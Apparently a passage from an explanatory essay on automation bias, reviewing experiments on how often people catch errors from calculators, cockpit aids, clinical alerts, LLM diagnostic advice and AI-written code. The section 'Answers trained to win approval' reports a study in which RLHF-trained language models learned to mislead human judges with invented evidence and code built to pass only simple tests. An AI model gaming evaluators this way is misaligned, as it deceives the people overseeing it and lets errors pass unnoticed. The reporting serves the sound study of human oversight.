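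A second experiment, with 120 new students, raised the error to 120 per cent. It also added two answers that broke basic rules of arithmetic: a negative product of two negative numbers, and a product of two fractions that was larger than either. A third experiment repeated the second with 122 students, who had a chance to win a $5 gift card if they did well.

| Problem | Correct answer | Answer shown | Suspicious, no prize | Suspicious, prize |
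|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,994 − 1,942 | 52 | 60 | 21% | – |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 564 | 648 | 7% | – |
| 1,994 − 1,942 | 52 | 114 | 61% | 55% |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 564 | 1,240 | 15% | 30% |
| −9 × −7 | 63 | −63 | 58% | 39% |
| 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 | 3.45 | 26% | 38% |

(Two percentages in the last column differ from the printed ones, which don't match the paper's own counts.)

These figures use a loose definition of suspicion, which includes students who retyped the problem, got the same wrong answer and accepted it. But they leave out students who did the sum without the calculator, and so could not be misled by it.

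Students were more suspicious of larger errors, but mainly when the problem described something familiar. In each experiment, half the students saw bare numbers and the other half read about a grandmother's age or a tuition bill. When LaCour and colleagues compared the experiments, the larger error made no significant difference to students who saw bare numbers. An answer of 114 is not suspicious by itself, but it is clearly wrong as the age in 1994 of a woman born in 1942.

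Students who scored higher on numeracy tests were more likely to become suspicious, though they used the calculator just as much. The prize seems to have improved scores on those tests but did not increase suspicion, so lack of motivation is unlikely to be the main explanation.

Checking a result also depends on expecting the right answer. The researchers asked for the value of −5.25², which is −27.6 because, by convention, squaring comes before the minus sign. In the second experiment, seven of the 120 students got this right. Most of the others expected a positive number, so they would probably have thought a correct calculator was broken.

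### Watching the instruments with and without an aid

LaCour's students had to supply their own evidence that the calculator was wrong, but in an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999, the evidence was on the screen. Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) calls it the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment.

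Eighty students followed a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers told them that the gauges and map were always right but the aid was not. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events (3 per cent), while students with it missed 2.44 (41 per cent). Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65 per cent), although the gauges or the map contradicted the instructions. Nine students followed all six and only one followed none.

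Psychologists call this *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of looking for oneself. Missing something because the aid did not announce it is an *omission error*, and following wrong advice is a *commission error*. People can make both errors without overestimating the aid. The students in Skitka's study thought that it announced about 81 per cent of events, when it actually announced 94 per cent, and they still relied on it too much.

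The aid nevertheless improved their performance overall, from 83.7 correct responses out of 100 to 88.7. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where it worked properly, a gain of 13 percentage points, and about 6 fewer on the other 12, a loss of 52 points. At those rates, the aid would do more good than harm until it failed on about one event in five, assuming that people behave the same way whatever the failure rate and that all mistakes matter equally. The second assumption is plainly wrong in a real cockpit, where missing a fire is much worse than forgetting to report a position.

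Experienced people make these errors too. Aviation Today reports that virtually all the pilots in a set of simulated flights shut down an engine because of a false fire warning, although the experimenters had reminded them of five other signs to look for. The same pilots wrote in a questionnaire afterwards that the warning alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that professional pilots also tended to "remember" expected signs that had never appeared. People's own accounts are therefore a poor guide to whether they check.

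Skitka also tested remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Neither adding a second person nor displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction reduced either kind of error. Telling students they must verify the instructions made no significant difference. Explaining automation bias to them reduced the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 to 2.6, but they missed as many unannounced events as before. This difference makes sense because a trained person can check an instruction when it appears, but has no prompt to look for an event that the aid fails to announce.

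### Prescriptions and mammograms

Later experiments have found the same pattern in medicine. In 2012, Goddard and colleagues reviewed 74 studies from healthcare, aviation and other fields. According to a summary by Ethical Psychology (2026), they found that wrong advice from clinical systems increased the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent. This is a relative increase, so a doctor who would get 40 cases in 100 wrong without advice would get about 50 wrong with incorrect advice.

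Some experiments have found much larger effects. For *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues asked 120 medical students to prescribe for nine imaginary patients. Each patient's list of medicines contained one serious mistake, which the students missed in 49 per cent of cases without computer alerts, 8 per cent with correct alerts and 78 per cent when the system gave an alert about a safe medicine instead. In 64 per cent of the cases with a false alert, they left out the safe medicine. The researchers had warned the students that alerts were occasionally wrong, and each alert linked to a reliable drug reference.

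Specialist knowledge helps people notice a wrong result, but not reliably. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 per cent among the least experienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced. A real product with so many errors would probably not stay in use for long, so the figures are better evidence of how people respond to a wrong suggestion than of how often patients would be harmed by one.

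The effort of checking also affects whether people notice errors. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies of AI advice, summarises an earlier review which concluded that people trust a system too much when it is hard to verify. Lyell's result doesn't fit this very well, because the students did no worse with eight medicines to check than with three, but looking up even three may have been more work than most of them would do.

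Romeo and Conti found that explaining an AI system's advice often fails to improve people's decisions, and that explanations that are too technical or too simple can increase misplaced trust, especially among less experienced people. They thought it more promising to have users do some checking of their own, because studies had found that people who put more effort into checking were less likely to accept wrong recommendations.

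### Answers trained to win approval

Developers can also make errors harder to notice without meaning to. When they train a language model on people's ratings, they usually build a second program that predicts the ratings, and reward the model for answers with high predictions. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect on people who then had to judge the answers. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

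In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and people had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, which people had ten minutes to read and test. The researchers had noticed that people usually tried only two or three simple tests on the programs, so instead of using ratings for this task, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests.

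| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 41% | 65% |
| Questions, general preferences of chatbot users | 47% | 70% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 30% | 48% |

Training had barely made the models better at the tasks. People put no less effort into checking the trained model's work. They used the full three minutes for the questions and spent slightly longer on its programs than on the untrained model's. But the trained model argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed all the tests that people thought of. In one example, the trained model's program passed 27 per cent of the full set of tests and the untrained model's passed 58 per cent, but only the untrained model's program failed the tests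 that people had written.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their answers were correct, and these models misled people much less often. The problem therefore came from rewarding a proxy for correctness that had the same weaknesses as the people whose judgments it imitated.

The experiment shows that a plausibility check loses some of its value when developers train a system to pass it. It cannot show how often people accept wrong answers today, because the models were small and are now badly out of date, and people had only three minutes to check an answer about several thousand words of text.

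### Physicians with newer models

More recent trials have used better models and more expert judges. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. This half scored 73 per cent for the quality of their reasoning, while the other half scored 85 per cent, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Since the advice on the other three cases was unaltered, the effect on the cases with planted errors was probably about twice as large.

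In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to help physicians decide when to be suspicious of a language model's advice. The 72 participants received advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Half also saw how accurate the model had been on a standard test, and a traffic light for each case that combined accuracy ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, though the true benefit could be anywhere from about 1 to 14 points.

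The traffic light makes checking much less work, and it can warn a physician who would otherwise see no reason to check. But Qazi and colleagues had planted the errors themselves, so the other models were not especially likely to make the same ones. If a model goes wrong because something is missing from the medical literature, the others may well make the same error, and the light will then be green.

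A reader who lacks the relevant knowledge may not suspect that a result is wrong. Many people, for example, ask for a literature review because they don't know the field and haven't read the papers. In *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), researchers had a Claude model choose the most relevant papers on their own research question and write a three-page review of them. The review seemed competent at first, but the researchers concluded that only someone who knew the field could spot its faults, and only someone who read the papers could fix them.

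### Twice as much code and no more reversals

Software companies have records of what happens after people accept AI output, and one large set looks reassuring. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI, measured in *pull requests* (proposed changes to the code). By April 2026 each developer was producing about twice as many, and the share of these that reversed an earlier change had fallen slightly.

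Human review had become thinner over the same period:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Reviewers took about 20 per cent longer over changes labelled as AI-written than over comparable ones, and wrote slightly more comments on them. But each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle, and approved most of the extra ones without comment.

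A developer can reverse a faulty change only after somebody has noticed the fault. An invented example shows why the share of reversals may not reveal a problem:

| | Before | After, same quality | After, worse quality and less checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Faulty changes | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Noticed and reversed | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Share reversed | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Faults left in the code | 2 | 4 | 12 |

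He and colleagues similarly say that reversals in their own data miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain, and that a growing volume of changes dilutes the share that are reversed. They also found that, soon after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. Bug fixes per developer had grown by an estimated 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 for changes in general, but the researchers could not tell whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They reasonably concluded that quality had not dropped suddenly, but they could not rule out a slower decline.

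### Errors that leave no record

Stories about computer errors have the same weakness as the count of reversals. The catch rate is the number of errors caught divided by the total, caught and missed, and nobody can tell a story about an error that nobody has noticed. The stories would look much the same whether people had caught nine in ten errors like Dantzig's vinegar or one in ten, so collecting more of them doesn't help to estimate the catch rate.

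The stories also tend to make detection look faster and more useful than it was. An error counts as caught once someone exposes it, even if others had relied on it for years. An absurd error also makes a better story than a result that was 15 per cent too high, so people probably hear most about the errors that are easiest to notice.

Experiments with planted errors avoid this problem because the researchers know how many errors there are. An organisation can do the same by slipping known errors into the results that people review. ThinkTech's *Overreliance on AI* notes that reviewers who know about a test may behave differently, so unannounced checks are more reliable, though harder to arrange. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, which may be harder to find because nobody thought of them in advance.

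A random audit of accepted results, like the one the Formal Conjectures maintainers did on their statements, measures real errors instead. Suppose reviewers correctly reject 60 faulty results and accept 1,000 others. Auditors check 100 of the accepted results, chosen at random, and find four errors. The 1,000 then probably contain about 40 errors, which makes the catch rate about 60 per cent. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 40 to 85 per cent. The auditors must include results that nobody doubts, and they need a better way of checking than the reviewers had, or they will miss the same errors.
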